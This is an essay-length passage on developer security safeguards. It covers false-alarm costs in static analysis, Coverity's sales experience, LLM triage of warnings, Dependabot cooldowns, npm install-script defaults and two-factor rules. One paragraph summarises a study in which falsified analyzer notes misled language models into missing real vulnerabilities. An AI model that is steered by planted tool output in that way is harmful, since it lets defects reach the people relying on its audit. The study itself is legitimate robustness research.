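### What a warning costs in attention

Suppose it takes five minutes to read a warning and decide what to do. The reading time per fix is five minutes divided by the share of warnings that lead to a fix:

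| | Warnings read per fix | Reading time per fix | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindBugs in the Fixit week | 6.2 | 31 minutes | $51 |
| Nine in ten warnings acted on | 1.1 | Under 6 minutes | $9 |

These costs arise before anyone changes a line of code. A fault that would cause $30 of trouble is worth finding in the second case but not the first.

The five minutes is an assumption. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five people at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who estimated about ten minutes per alarm. A second person then spends another ten minutes checking each alarm the first dismissed. At ten minutes a warning, both reading times in the table would double, but using the FindBugs lead developer's figure of 1,500 removed issues would lower the Fixit time to about 13 minutes.

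Nine in ten is also Google's target, not a measured fix rate. Over 90 days, Tricorder received an average of 716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful" clicks a day, out of 93,000 findings. Most of those findings concerned unchanged lines, which the review tool hid by default. Google couldn't tell how often developers had read the other findings and ignored them. Some developers also fixed issues before a reviewer could click anything. So although clicks can show that an analyzer annoys people, they don't measure how often developers act on its warnings.

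A developer who has read five useless warnings may skip the sixth, even if it is correct and serious. The table omits this further effect of false alarms. People may similarly get used to approving a coding agent's permission prompts without reading them. A noisy analyzer can therefore make an accurate one used alongside it less useful, which gives a company a reason to remove the noisy one even if it finds some real faults.

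### What the filter leaves out

Google's limits on warnings make them pleasant to work with, but also exclude serious faults. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that many problems "are still serious" even though a program can't always detect them correctly or fix them mechanically. Some of these appear as review comments instead. Others need more complicated analysis, whose warnings may be hard to explain or too often wrong.

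In 2018 all the static analyses that Google used widely were fairly simple, and none followed values across procedures throughout the code base. This was partly because of the effort needed to build such a system and reduce its false positives. Facebook faced the same trade-off and decided that missed faults mattered enough to justify the deeper analysis in Infer. It is hard to say which company was right because neither can count the faults it missed.

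A fixed limit on false alarms also fails to account for how much a fault would cost. A hypothetical check might be right only one time in five but find faults that would cost $10,000 each. At five minutes a warning, a developer would spend 25 minutes, or about $42, to find each one. The company should pay this, but a 10 percent limit would rule the check out. *Lessons* uses the 10 percent limit, which its lead author chose "somewhat arbitrarily", although it turned out to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies.

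There is still a good argument for applying it to warnings that everyone sees. The calculation for the invented check assumes that developers keep reading carefully when four out of five warnings are false alarms, and the experience with FindBugs suggests that they won't. One solution is to show such warnings only to people who choose to see them. Google did this with its noisier nightly results and found it useful where a dedicated team went through them. It also offered about 70 optional analyses, and by 2018 about 2,500 projects had enabled at least one.

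### Language models that triage warnings

A language model can read a warning for a few cents, so a company might use one to discard false alarms before any developer sees them. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The true proportion of false alarms was probably above 90 percent, because the researchers had excluded many whose surrounding code was missing.

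Simply asking a model whether an alarm was real worked badly. Depending on the model, this removed 26 to 52 percent of the false alarms but also discarded 16 to 38 percent of the real bugs. The best method used static analysis to find the conditions required for the fault to occur, then had the model judge whether they could all hold at once. This removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms for at most 12 cents each, but it still lost 12 to 25 percent of the real bugs.

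Claude Opus 4, which lost the fewest real bugs, would cut the list from 433 alarms to about 110, of which 92 were real. A developer would read 1.2 alarms per real bug instead of 4.1. That is close to Google's standard, but the developer would not see the other 13 real bugs. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

A newer model still discarded real bugs in a test on different code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40, depending on the method.

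Li and colleagues argue that dismissing a warning is inherently harder than confirming one, because it requires ruling out every way of triggering the bug rather than finding just one. In one of their examples, a driver rejects any number above 16 before using it to control how much data it writes. A certain huge negative number passes this check but becomes 17 when the program stores it in fewer bits, so the driver writes past the end of its list. Both a human reviewer and an earlier filter based on a language model had missed this bug.

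The paper's own system, EVIDENT, gives the model a smaller task, which is to write a short program that reproduces the relevant part of the driver. A precise static analyzer then examines every value the inputs could take. Further checks look for signs that the model has left out something important, such as the negative numbers in the example. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the short program passes these checks and the analyzer can rule out the error. Across four models, it removed 49 to 64 percent of the false alarms and kept the warnings for all 40 bugs.

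The drawback is a longer list of warnings. In the best case, EVIDENT left 98, of which 40 were real, so a developer would still read about two and a half warnings per bug, compared with five before. That may be acceptable to engineers who maintain device drivers, but Google allows far fewer false alarms in ordinary code review.

Combining a model with an analyzer can also introduce errors. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to audit, along with notes from a static analyzer, some of which they had falsified. When a note falsely reported that the code contained a necessary safety check, the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about missing checks did much less damage, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models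 to be careful didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and could have been chance.

How well triage works also varies a great deal with the code and the type of warning. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested three models on four sets of warnings that the models could not have seen in training. The best model's F1 score, which would be 1 if it identified every false alarm without dismissing any real fault, ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Letting models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, mostly made no difference.

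Another option is to repair the checks that cause the false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) traces recurring false alarms from CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, to their causes in the source code and then rewrites the relevant checks. Google's analyzer writers did much the same when developers clicked "Not useful". Rewriting a check takes more work than adding a filter, but people can inspect and test the new check before relying on it.

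The triage experiments measured how well models sort warnings, which only partly determines the fix rate. A shorter list should encourage developers to act if it reaches them while they are still working on the code. But they will notice every false alarm that remains and rarely learn of a real bug that the filter removed, so a company selling such a filter has a commercial reason to make it too aggressive. Buyers can protect themselves by running the filter on warnings about bugs they have already confirmed and counting how many it discards.

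## What sells a commercial security tool

Google and Facebook could adjust their own analyzers whenever their engineers complained. A company that sells an analyzer first has to persuade a customer to pay for it, and the person who pays may never read a warning. Coverity grew out of a Stanford research project and began selling a static analyzer in 2002. Its staff describe what they learned from customers in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010). As researchers, they had typically run the tool over a few million lines of Linux, counted the bugs and published the results. They expected selling it to take little more than attractive packaging.

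### A sale in one day

Coverity sold its analyzer through trials at the customer's office. An engineer ran the tool on the customer's code in the morning and presented the results with a salesperson that afternoon, although trials on larger programs later took two days or more. The engineer had never seen the code, which might be 20 or 30 million lines long, and had no time to pick out the best findings. Programmers at the meeting could ask about any warning, and the engineer had to explain it on the spot.

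Sending two people to run a trial was expensive for Coverity, but the trial was free for the customer, so almost anyone at a company could invite Coverity in. Chou, Chelf and colleagues add in *A couple billion lines of code later* that the buyer in these early sales was often also the user.

Success in a trial depended partly on whether the tool worked with the customer's build system, the software that assembles its programs. Customers refused to let Coverity change theirs. Coverity's first method worked only with a common build program named "make", and the company lost one prospect that used something else. At another company, the tool misread a folder name, and the build then deleted every file on the machine. Coverity switched to watching the customer's normal build and recording which files it compiled. Chou and colleagues suggest that in the early 2000s this change may have mattered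 more than the quality of the analysis. Huuck (2014), in *Technology Transfer*, reports that the makers of Goanna, a competing analyzer, found managers just as protective of their build systems and arrived at a similar solution.

False alarms could also ruin a trial. If the first three or so warnings were wrong, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. In longer use, a false positive rate above 30 percent easily caused trouble, because people stopped paying attention and began to label complicated but real bugs as false. Coverity aimed for less than 20 percent in its established checks, and it typically chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. It took special care to avoid silly false alarms, because an expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's company, and the champion's rivals could ridicule a silly warning.

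Programmers also often labelled correct warnings false when they didn't understand them. One wrongly insisted that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of a list. Coverity therefore dropped some checks that worked. For many years it left out concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, because they were too difficult to explain to many users, even though finding them was not especially difficult.

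As a result, the commercial product used far more sophisticated analysis than the research version to remove false alarms, since users never had to follow that analysis. It used simpler analysis to generate warnings, because a programmer had to be able to retrace the reasoning.

### Why customers resisted a better tool

Customers wanted the same results from one run to the next, even if their code and the tool had changed. Coverity tried to keep changes in the reported bugs below 5 percent per release. This ruled out many improvements, including any that relied on random sampling, which would have helped with very large programs. When one new version explored the branches of a program in a different order, the number of reported errors fluctuated by 20 percent, and customers were furious. The tool could also use what it had learned in its first scan to find more bugs with fewer false alarms,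 but customers often turned this off to keep the results stable.

Managers had a further reason to dislike improvements, because a falling bug count could earn them a bonus and a better analyzer could raise the count. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about half of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, and the count jumped from about 1,200 to 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the staff's work and that Coverity had missed so many errors the first time. Chou and colleagues tell what seems to be the same story with 2,600 errors after the upgrade, so the exact figures are doubtful.

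Some customers never upgraded the analyzer, and a few paid to renew their licence without installing the new version. Others refused to upgrade just before a release. These were most often companies that used the tool to decide whether the release could go ahead. They may have had good reason, since a sudden batch of new warnings could have delayed the product, but they were relying on an older analyzer when finding a bug mattered most.

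Coverity customers with more than about 1,000 bugs usually recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones, a practice the company's staff call baselining. The staff came to see this as fairly rational, because changing old code that works can break it. A buyer can therefore pay for a tool that finds many real faults and deliberately leave most of them in place.

### Customers bought it anyway

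Despite these frustrations, Coverity grew quickly. About 700 customers had licensed its analyzer by December 2009. In *Static Analysis Tools in Industry*, co-founder Chou (2011) puts the number at more than 1,100 by mid-2011. Coverity took no venture funding until 2007, and in *System-specific static bug finding*, Engler, Chou and colleagues describe it as cash-positive from the start.

Selling also became much easier as such tools spread. More prospective customers knew someone who used one, had a competitor that used one, or had used one in a previous job. One networking company agreed to buy Coverity's product and laid off 110 people a week later. Some of those workers suggested a trial to their new employers, which led to four more sales.

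The market rewarded Coverity's analyzer, as measured by revenue and customer numbers. However, this evidence comes from the seller, which survived. A company with an equally good analyzer that ran trials poorly might have left no record. The product customers bought also lacked some useful checks, which Coverity had removed so that it would sell.

The easiest sale was to a group that had just suffered badly from a particular bug, provided the tool found that bug in the trial. If the tool missed it, hundreds of other findings made little difference. Buyers can learn something from this test about which faults a tool misses, which they normally can't see, but a single bug is a tiny sample.

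### What predicts whether developers use security tools

Coverity's experience suggests that people adopt such tools partly because others have them. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) tested this with a survey in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*. Of 194 respondents at 14 companies, 130 never or almost never used security tools. To include more users, they also recruited 61 people through mailing lists for such tools, all but two of whom used them.

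Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement.

| Statement | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use security tools | 4.37 |
| Security tools make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 |
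| Users of security tools have more prestige in my organisation | 3.16 |
| My superiors reward me for writing secure software | 1.84 |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

Suppose 20 percent of developers who answer neutrally use security tools. Among those who agree one point more strongly with the first statement, about 53 percent would use them. For the last statement, the figure would be only about 27 percent. Developers who consider security very important in their work are therefore only slightly more likely to use tools that check for it.

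The size of these effects is uncertain because of how the researchers recruited respondents. Nearly half of the tool users came from the mailing lists, while almost all the non-users came from the companies. People who subscribe to a security tool's mailing list have probably seen how others use it, which would inflate the first figure. Using a tool may also lead people to notice colleagues who use it.

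Witschey and colleagues then combined the statements in one model to separate their effects. Having seen others use the tools was still the strongest predictor, at 3.69. The expectations of superiors were no longer a predictor, but automatic analysis of the developer's code still was, at 2.67. That last result is nearly circular, because the survey counted people as users if security tools automatically analysed their code.

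Other evidence suggests that employers matter. The same research group had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers, and everyone whose employer required a security tool used it. Witschey and colleagues contrast this with hospitals, where staff often get around rules requiring them to scan barcodes on patients and drugs. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, told Dark Reading that he had not expected management to play such a big part (*What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools -- Or Not*, 2015).

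Requiring developers to use a tool doesn't guarantee that they act on its warnings, though. Facebook's nightly reports went to the assigned developers but led to almost no repairs. The survey asked how often people used tools and did not measure fix rates.

### How compliance rules create demand

A manager may require a tool because someone outside the company demands it. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security rules for companies that handle card payments, and other standards cover software in cars and aircraft. Chou lists compliance with several of these standards among the problems customers wanted to solve. Goanna came with checks for MISRA, a set of rules for writing safety-critical C code.

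*False negative*, an interview study by Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023), shows how compliance requirements can influence a purchase. The researchers interviewed 20 people, mostly developers and engineers, who used security analyzers or helped select them. Fourteen worked on products that had to meet a privacy or security standard or were critical to safety. A senior engineer at a financial technology company thought the company had chosen its analyzer because of PCI DSS or some other regulatory requirement, but couldn't remember which. The engineer also estimated that 80 percent of the warnings from a tool then in use were false, and said the rest were seldom serious.

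Compliance benefits a buyer even if the tool prevents no losses. Suppose a company needs an analyzer to keep a $200,000 contract. It will pay $50,000 for one that saves it only $10,000 a year in expected losses. But any analyzer that satisfies the customer's auditor will protect the contract, so the requirement gives the company no reason to pay for a more accurate one.

A security tool's effect on the code depends on how the company and its developers respond to what it finds. One interviewee's company served the government and needed certification. If the security team found a vulnerability the day before a release, the company postponed the release and fixed it. Another interviewee recalled a team under "extreme pressure" to get past the analyzer because the security team would not otherwise approve its work. The team worked late to resolve the warnings, but the interviewee admitted to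 trying to evade the checks too. The same interviewee's previous employer had cared about security only when a client insisted.

Compliance rules can also make a tool harder to sell. Changing the compiler for a safety-critical product may require an expensive new certification, so some customers keep compilers that are decades old. Coverity had to support these compilers, and bought copies on eBay when it could not get them any other way.

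These examples show that rules create some sales that would not otherwise happen, but neither Chou nor Ami and colleagues measured how large a share of the market depends on rules.

### What practitioners want and how they choose

Nearly all the people Ami and colleagues interviewed said they would accept more false alarms to miss fewer vulnerabilities. An engineer who worked on car sensors, where a bug could cost millions, said, "I don't care if there are 10 false positives." A healthcare developer would accept five false positives to avoid missing one vulnerability. Some considered a tool practical even if 80 percent or more of its warnings were false. But most of the Microsoft developers Christakis and Bird surveyed would not accept even 20 percent.

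Yet hardly any interviewees chose a tool by testing how many vulnerabilities it missed. Only the car-sensor engineer described a thorough comparison, which began with 10 to 15 products and ended with tests of four. Even then, the engineer's company picked the most usable one. Six interviewees had relied only on popularity, good documentation or ease of use, and four on previous experience or familiarity. Most did not know of any public benchmarks, and the others distrusted them, partly because vendors add unrealistic cases that their own products catch.

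This looks much like Grigg's market for silver bullets, in which buyers who can't judge a security product copy one another. One interviewee's team took what it regarded as the industry standard. Another thought a tool must be good because many developers had starred it. Copying others takes little effort, and popular tools may well be better, but it gives a vendor little reason to make its tool miss fewer vulnerabilities.

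Perhaps buyers want a tool that finds every problem, while users want few false alarms. That would explain why studies of the two groups disagree, and some of the interviews support it. An engineer in law enforcement preferred an annoying tool to one that missed problems, and argued that developers could not be trusted to decide which warnings to ignore. Google treats the developer's decision as final when it measures effective false positives. A person responsible for security can reasonably object, especially if somebody else has to read the warnings.

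But most of the interviewees were developers or engineers, so their jobs can't explain the whole disagreement. Users also disagree about whether false alarms are worse than missed faults. When Christakis and Bird made developers choose between the two, the developers split almost evenly.

Tolerance for false positives probably also depends on the kind of fault. Ami and colleagues asked about security vulnerabilities, whereas the Microsoft survey covered program analysis in general. Chou and colleagues mention that some users, particularly security staff, accepted a false positive rate of 70 percent or more.

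It also matters whether a long list of warnings contains any real problems. A developer of a Java web server tried several security analyzers and found only false alarms, because the server has to handle unusual requests that these tools treat as dangerous. The developer would have read through 100 false alarms if the list was likely to include real problems. Another interviewee told an employer that a tool was a waste of time when only 20 percent of its warnings were right. People who sincerely tell an interviewer that they prefer false alarms to missed vulnerabilities can still give up after a week of reading false alarms.

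The conflict therefore arises partly because buyers and users differ, mainly in who spends the time and who benefits. Reading several false alarms to find one real fault is worthwhile for a company that could lose millions, but may not seem so to a developer who won't bear the loss. The researchers interviewed 20 people, whom they recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common either attitude is.

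### Being bought and being used

As tools spread, vendors also sold to people further from the code. Chou observes that the more senior the buyer, the more a vendor can charge and the less the buyer understands the product. Senior buyers want figures that prove the tool's value. They also want few vendors and coverage of all their code, so Coverity had to support more programming languages and obscure compilers. Developers want results within a coffee break and quickly dismiss a tool that makes a stupid mistake.

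| | To be bought | To be used |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers all the company's code and required standards | Finds faults in the code the developer is changing |
| Results | Finds an impressive bug in the trial | Gives few false alarms and explains each fault |
| Progress | Shows a falling bug count | Finds new kinds of fault as it improves |
| Recommendation | Has a strong reputation or satisfies an auditor | Is visibly useful to colleagues |

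Many of these requirements are compatible. A clear warning about a serious bug impresses the buyer in a trial and helps the developer afterwards. Low false positive rates helped Coverity do both.

Removing false positives can hurt sales when the buyer counts warnings. Chou and colleagues describe a trial that produced 700 reports, after which Coverity removed 300 false positives. The change would save developers time, but a customer who reran the tool before buying might think it had become worse at finding bugs. A competitor with many more false alarms could also look better.

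After the sale, the incentives can reverse, because the buyer wants the number of reported faults to fall and doesn't welcome an upgrade that finds more real ones. Most large customers responded by upgrading once a year and resetting the baseline, which let them install better checks without erasing the manager's earlier progress. It also let them leave unfixed the old faults that the new checks found.

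Renewals give the vendor some reason to care whether developers use the tool. Coverity mostly sold licences for one or three years, and Chou warns that customers are unlikely to renew if developers don't adopt the tool. This pressure is weaker when the customer bought the tool to satisfy an auditor.

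## Optional settings and defaults in package managers, runtimes and code hosting

Many safeguards in developer tools are free, so toolmakers don't have to persuade anyone to buy them. But toolmakers still have to decide whether to offer a safeguard as an option or turn it on for everyone. Most programmers leave most options unchanged, so this decision largely determines how many projects the safeguard protects.

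### An optional cooldown

When one of a project's dependencies has a new version, GitHub's Dependabot can open a pull request to update it. This saves work, but it can also propose a malicious release minutes after an attacker publishes it. In July 2025 GitHub added an optional cooldown to Dependabot, which holds back the pull request until the new version reaches a set age, such as seven days.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured how many projects had adopted the cooldown after ten months. The study started with the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (about 9 percent) had adopted the cooldown. Most of the popular repositories had no Dependabot configuration file. Including them lowers the share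 to about 1.5 percent, though some of them may use a different update tool.

The researchers read the messages and discussions that accompanied each change to find out why projects adopted the cooldown. They found no stated reason in 43 cases. Of the other 92 projects, 83 mentioned security, six only wanted fewer pull requests, and three had copied a shared configuration. Security was the only motive for 75 projects, 43 of which were responding to a linter. One such linter, zizmor, checks the files that control a project's automated tasks on GitHub and can warn about a missing cooldown.

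So a large share of the adopters added this safeguard because another safeguard prompted them to. They evidently had no strong objection to waiting, and may have been unaware of the option or never got round to setting it. The same could be true of many projects that didn't adopt it.

Adopters also kept their settings simple. A repository can set a cooldown for each kind of package it uses, such as npm or Python packages. Of these cooldowns, 97 percent had one general delay, most often seven days. Fewer than 10 percent used the separate delays that Dependabot offers for major, minor and patch releases. When adopters later changed the general delay, they always lengthened it, from three or four days to seven.

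No repository had abandoned the cooldown by the end of the study. Three repositories belonging to Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, removed it while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, then restored it. The low uptake therefore doesn't seem to come from people trying the cooldown and disliking it. But adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, the last two months of the study, so many adopters had little time to change their minds.

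The median project that chose a cooldown received 54 pull requests from Dependabot during the study, compared with 19 for the median non-adopter, and had twice as many contributors. About 55 percent of adopters had published a security policy, compared with 34 percent of non-adopters. An option like this may mostly reach projects that already pay attention to security and have people to look after it.

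Other free safeguards have had similarly low uptake. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) examined the 60 most-starred repositories in each of ten programming languages that GitHub's CodeQL analyzer supports. In December 2022, 13.5 percent of them had an active workflow that ran CodeQL automatically. The share was 35 percent for Go, 10 percent for Python and one in 60 for Kotlin. These figures are four years old, and they count projects that used another analyzer instead as non-users.

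*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) used OpenSSF Scorecard to grade 3,248 repositories of scientific software. Among those with a result, 85.5 percent had no tool for updating dependencies automatically. Nearly 70 percent scored zero on branch protection. This is partly because almost two-thirds of the projects were archived or inactive, and an abandoned project has little use for either safeguard.

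### When the cooldown became the default

On 14 July 2026, about a year after introducing the option, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot version updates. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), the default applies to every kind of package Dependabot supports. Projects can choose a different delay or opt out. Updates that fix known security holes still arrive immediately.

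Even a default that many people reject can protect far more projects than an opt-in setting. If a cooldown had been the default and half of the 1,462 projects in the study had opted out, the other 731 would still have had one, more than five times as many as chose one.

But wider coverage would not show that programmers want the cooldown, because a team can keep the default without ever noticing the three-day wait. Tanaka and colleagues recommend that future studies report separate counts for projects that keep the default, those that customise it and those that opt out.

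GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites attacks such as one in September 2025 to explain the choice of three days. An attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours before npm removed them.

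If a malicious version of a package is available for two hours, a project that checks for updates once a day at a random time has about a one in twelve chance of checking during that period. More than half of the schedules in Dependabot configurations are daily, according to earlier research that Tanaka and colleagues cite. If 100,000 projects checked daily, about 8,000 would receive a pull request containing the malicious version, and their automated tests might install it before anybody looked at the change. With a three-day cooldown, Dependabot would not propose it to any of them.

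GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months or a maintainer who sabotages a package. A cooldown also delays ordinary bug fixes, and it helps only if somebody discovers the malicious version during the wait. Everyone else can wait safely if researchers and automated scanners usually find such versions, but if early users usually find them, a cooldown for everyone would partly just postpone the discovery.

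Cooldowns were originally meant to prevent broken builds rather than attacks. Renovate, a rival update tool, has offered one since 2019. npm lets publishers withdraw a new package within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already switched to it. Waiting three days avoided this problem, so cooldowns were useful even to teams that didn't worry about attackers.

### How npm ran strangers' code

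GitHub owns npm, which is both the main JavaScript registry and the package manager that comes with Node.js, the most common program for running JavaScript outside a browser. A few packages need to run a script when they are installed, for example to compile a component for the user's type of computer. For sixteen years, npm automatically ran the install scripts of every package it installed, including the dependencies of dependencies, so a programmer who chose ten packages might run code from hundreds of others.

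An install script has the same access to the computer as the programmer who starts the installation, so it can read passwords and access keys stored there. An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can publish a new version of a package with a harmful install script. Anyone who installs that version runs the script, even if they never use the package in a program.

The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 made this kind of attack spread by itself. It stole access keys from the automated build systems where many projects keep them, and used any publishing keys it found to release infected versions of more packages. A single careless or unlucky maintainer could endanger the users of many unrelated projects.

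The axios incident showed how much damage an attack on one package could do. Programmers use axios to send requests over the web, and it had about 83 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had hijacked a maintainer's account published two malicious versions. These added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose install script gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The attacker had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js eighteen hours earlier, presumably to make the package look less suspicious. npm removed the malicious axios versions after two to three hours. Axios was downloaded roughly half a million times an hour, so even that was a long time, although many projects were protected because they had pinned an older version.

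npm had long offered an option to ignore install scripts. The author of the blog blog.stephane-robert.info had almost never seen it enabled in production. The option also had a hole. A package installed directly from the version-control system Git could include settings that made npm run a fake copy of Git, even if the user had told npm to ignore scripts.

pnpm, a rival package manager that installs packages from the same registry, was the first of the two to change its default:

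| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | pnpm 10 | Blocks dependencies' install scripts by default |
| February 2026 | npm 11.10 | Offers an optional cooldown |
| April 2026 | pnpm 11 | Imposes a 24-hour cooldown by default |
| July 2026 | npm 12 | Blocks dependencies' install scripts by default |

pnpm 10 came out eighteen months before npm 12 and several months before Shai-Hulud. Yarn, Bun and Deno, which also install JavaScript packages, had all blocked these scripts before npm did. npm 12 still leaves its own cooldown off unless the user sets it.

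### What broke in npm 12

npm 12 blocks more than ordinary install scripts. It doesn't automatically compile components for a package that contains a certain build file, a route that attackers had begun to use because some scanners looked only for scripts. It also refuses packages that come from Git or from an arbitrary web address unless the user allows them.

GitHub gave users about a month's notice, and recent versions of npm 11 already warned about everything that npm 12 would block. In that notice, GitHub (2026) advised users to list the packages with scripts, approve those they trusted and save the approvals with the project. Colleagues on the same project then don't have to repeat the work.

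Some popular packages stop working without approval for their install scripts. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, lists sharp, which processes images, and Playwright, which downloads browsers for testing websites. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, and so has an interest in the subject, but the list is easy to check.

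npm's developers tried to limit the disruption. When npm 12 comes across a script that nobody has approved, it skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. A team that would rather stop at once can turn on a stricter setting. The disadvantage of the gentler default is that a package may appear to install properly and then fail later, when a program tries to load a component that npm never compiled. A programmer who missed the warning may take a while to find the cause.

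The developers also reversed an unrelated change in npm 12 that would have rejected any configuration file with an unknown setting. Many teams have old settings in these files, and Gooding notes that this kind of obstacle can stall a security upgrade. A programmer who delays upgrading to npm 12 because of a harmless old setting also goes without its protection against install scripts.

Approving a script takes judgement as well as time. npm shows the command that a script will run, but not whether the script will contact the internet or read secret keys. Suppose ten of a project's 500 packages need scripts. Approving all ten unread takes a minute, while reading them properly could take an afternoon. Many people will probably trust a package with a well-known name, which is reasonable unless someone has hijacked the account that publishes it.

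Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop harmful code that runs when a program uses the package. The code that the attacker hid in chalk and debug ran in web browsers, where it replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses. npm 12's new default wouldn't have prevented that, but a three-day cooldown would have. Blocking scripts does protect a user who installs a malicious version after the cooldown has ended, if the harmful code is in an install script. The two safeguards therefore work best together, and pnpm enables both by default.

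### How quickly a new default reaches users

Dependabot runs on GitHub's servers, so GitHub could change how it behaves for everyone on github.com at once. npm runs on the user's computer, so the old default remains until someone upgrades npm. Most people get npm as part of Node, so how quickly npm 12 spreads depends partly on how quickly they upgrade Node.

Upgrading can be slow. NodeSource (2026), a company that provides support for Node, found more than 136 million downloads of Node 18 and Node 20 in official data for July 2026. Both versions had stopped receiving regular updates, and both come with older versions of npm. Automated systems download the same version repeatedly, so the number of people affected is far smaller, but attackers also look for access keys in those systems.

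The first test version of Node 27, released on 29 October 2026, includes npm 12 (Gonzaga, 2026, *Node.js 27.0.0-alpha.0.0.0 (Alpha)*). In July, npm's developers had hoped to add npm 12 to Node 24 and Node 26 too, but the decision was up to Node's release team, and changes that break existing projects are unwelcome in versions that people choose for their stability. The decision matters for years because Node 26 will receive updates until April 2029 (Lau, 2026, *Node.js 26.13.0 (LTS)*).

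### Mandatory two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. The extra step inconveniences maintainers, but much of the benefit goes to the people who install their packages. Large platforms no longer leave this choice to maintainers. In 2023, GitHub began requiring two-factor login for people who contribute code, and PyPI has required it for every account that publishes packages since 1 January 2024.

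High uptake of a compulsory safeguard is weak evidence that people like it. Whether they leave is a better test, but Python maintainers can hardly leave PyPI. Python's standard installer looks for packages there, so a maintainer who moved elsewhere would lose most potential users.

PyPI and npm also have to accommodate automated releases, because a program can't get a code from a maintainer's phone. npm let maintainers create access tokens that work without this second factor. A token is in effect a long password for a program, so attackers such as those behind Shai-Hulud could get around the login rule by stealing one.

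npm has therefore narrowed the exemption. It deleted all tokens of an older type in December 2025 and limited the life of newer ones to 90 days. Maintainers then had to keep replacing them, and some looked for shortcuts. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out two further steps. From August 2026, tokens that skip the second factor were to lose the power to change accounts or create other tokens. From about January 2027, they will no longer be able to publish a package directly. A program can still prepare a release, but a person will have to approve it with a second factor.

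Maintainers can avoid this manual step with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release directly from a build service that the project has named in advance. This leaves no long-lived token to steal. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and npm in 2025. It works only with the large build services so far, and maintainers who publish from elsewhere still need tokens. It also makes the security of many packages depend on a few companies.

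In July 2026, PyPI stopped letting publishers add files to releases more than fourteen days old, which prevents an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old version that people trust. Maintainers who want to support a new version of Python now have to publish a new release. PyPI's analysis found that this would affect 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects. A platform with this much data can estimate how much disruption a rule will cause and choose one that affects few people.

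### Deno, Bun and Node

Node, Deno and Bun are runtimes, programs that run JavaScript outside a browser. By default, Node lets programs read files and use the network. Ryan Dahl, who created Node, later launched Deno, which blocks both until the user allows them. Bun, like Node, allows both by default, and it has competed mainly on speed.

| | Node | Deno | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files and network | Allowed by default | Blocked by default | Allowed by default |
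| Dependencies' install scripts | Blocked by default since npm 12 | Blocked by default | Blocked except for trusted packages |
| npm packages in the first full release | Supported | No built-in support | Supported |

Neither Deno nor Bun has displaced Node. Bun was designed from the start to run existing Node programs, but Deno 1.0, released in 2020, had no built-in support for npm packages, which Deno added only in 2022. Until then, a team that switched to Deno would have had to find replacements for much of the code it relied on. We therefore can't tell from Deno's position behind Node whether its permissions, its early lack of npm support or simple habit kept people away.

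Bun competes on speed, but it also blocked most install scripts before npm did. This safeguard has little downside for Bun, because few packages need an install script and skipping one saves the time it would take to run.

Deno's permissions get in the way much more often. Almost every web server needs the network, and most need files as well, so a programmer has to grant permission for programs that are working as intended. When Deno blocks one of these programs, the block resembles a false alarm from a static analyzer. Deno lets users specify which files and sites a program may use, but a single option also allows everything. Anyone who uses that option out of impatience gets no more protection than from Node. Makers of coding agents face a similar problem with permission prompts.

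Node now has a permission system too, but it is optional. *Node.js 26.1.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026) describes an experimental feature that lets JavaScript call other compiled programs and can corrupt memory if a programmer makes a mistake. The feature requires a specific permission if the user has turned the permission system on. Making the system compulsory would break many existing Node programs, whereas Deno had no existing programs to break when it began.

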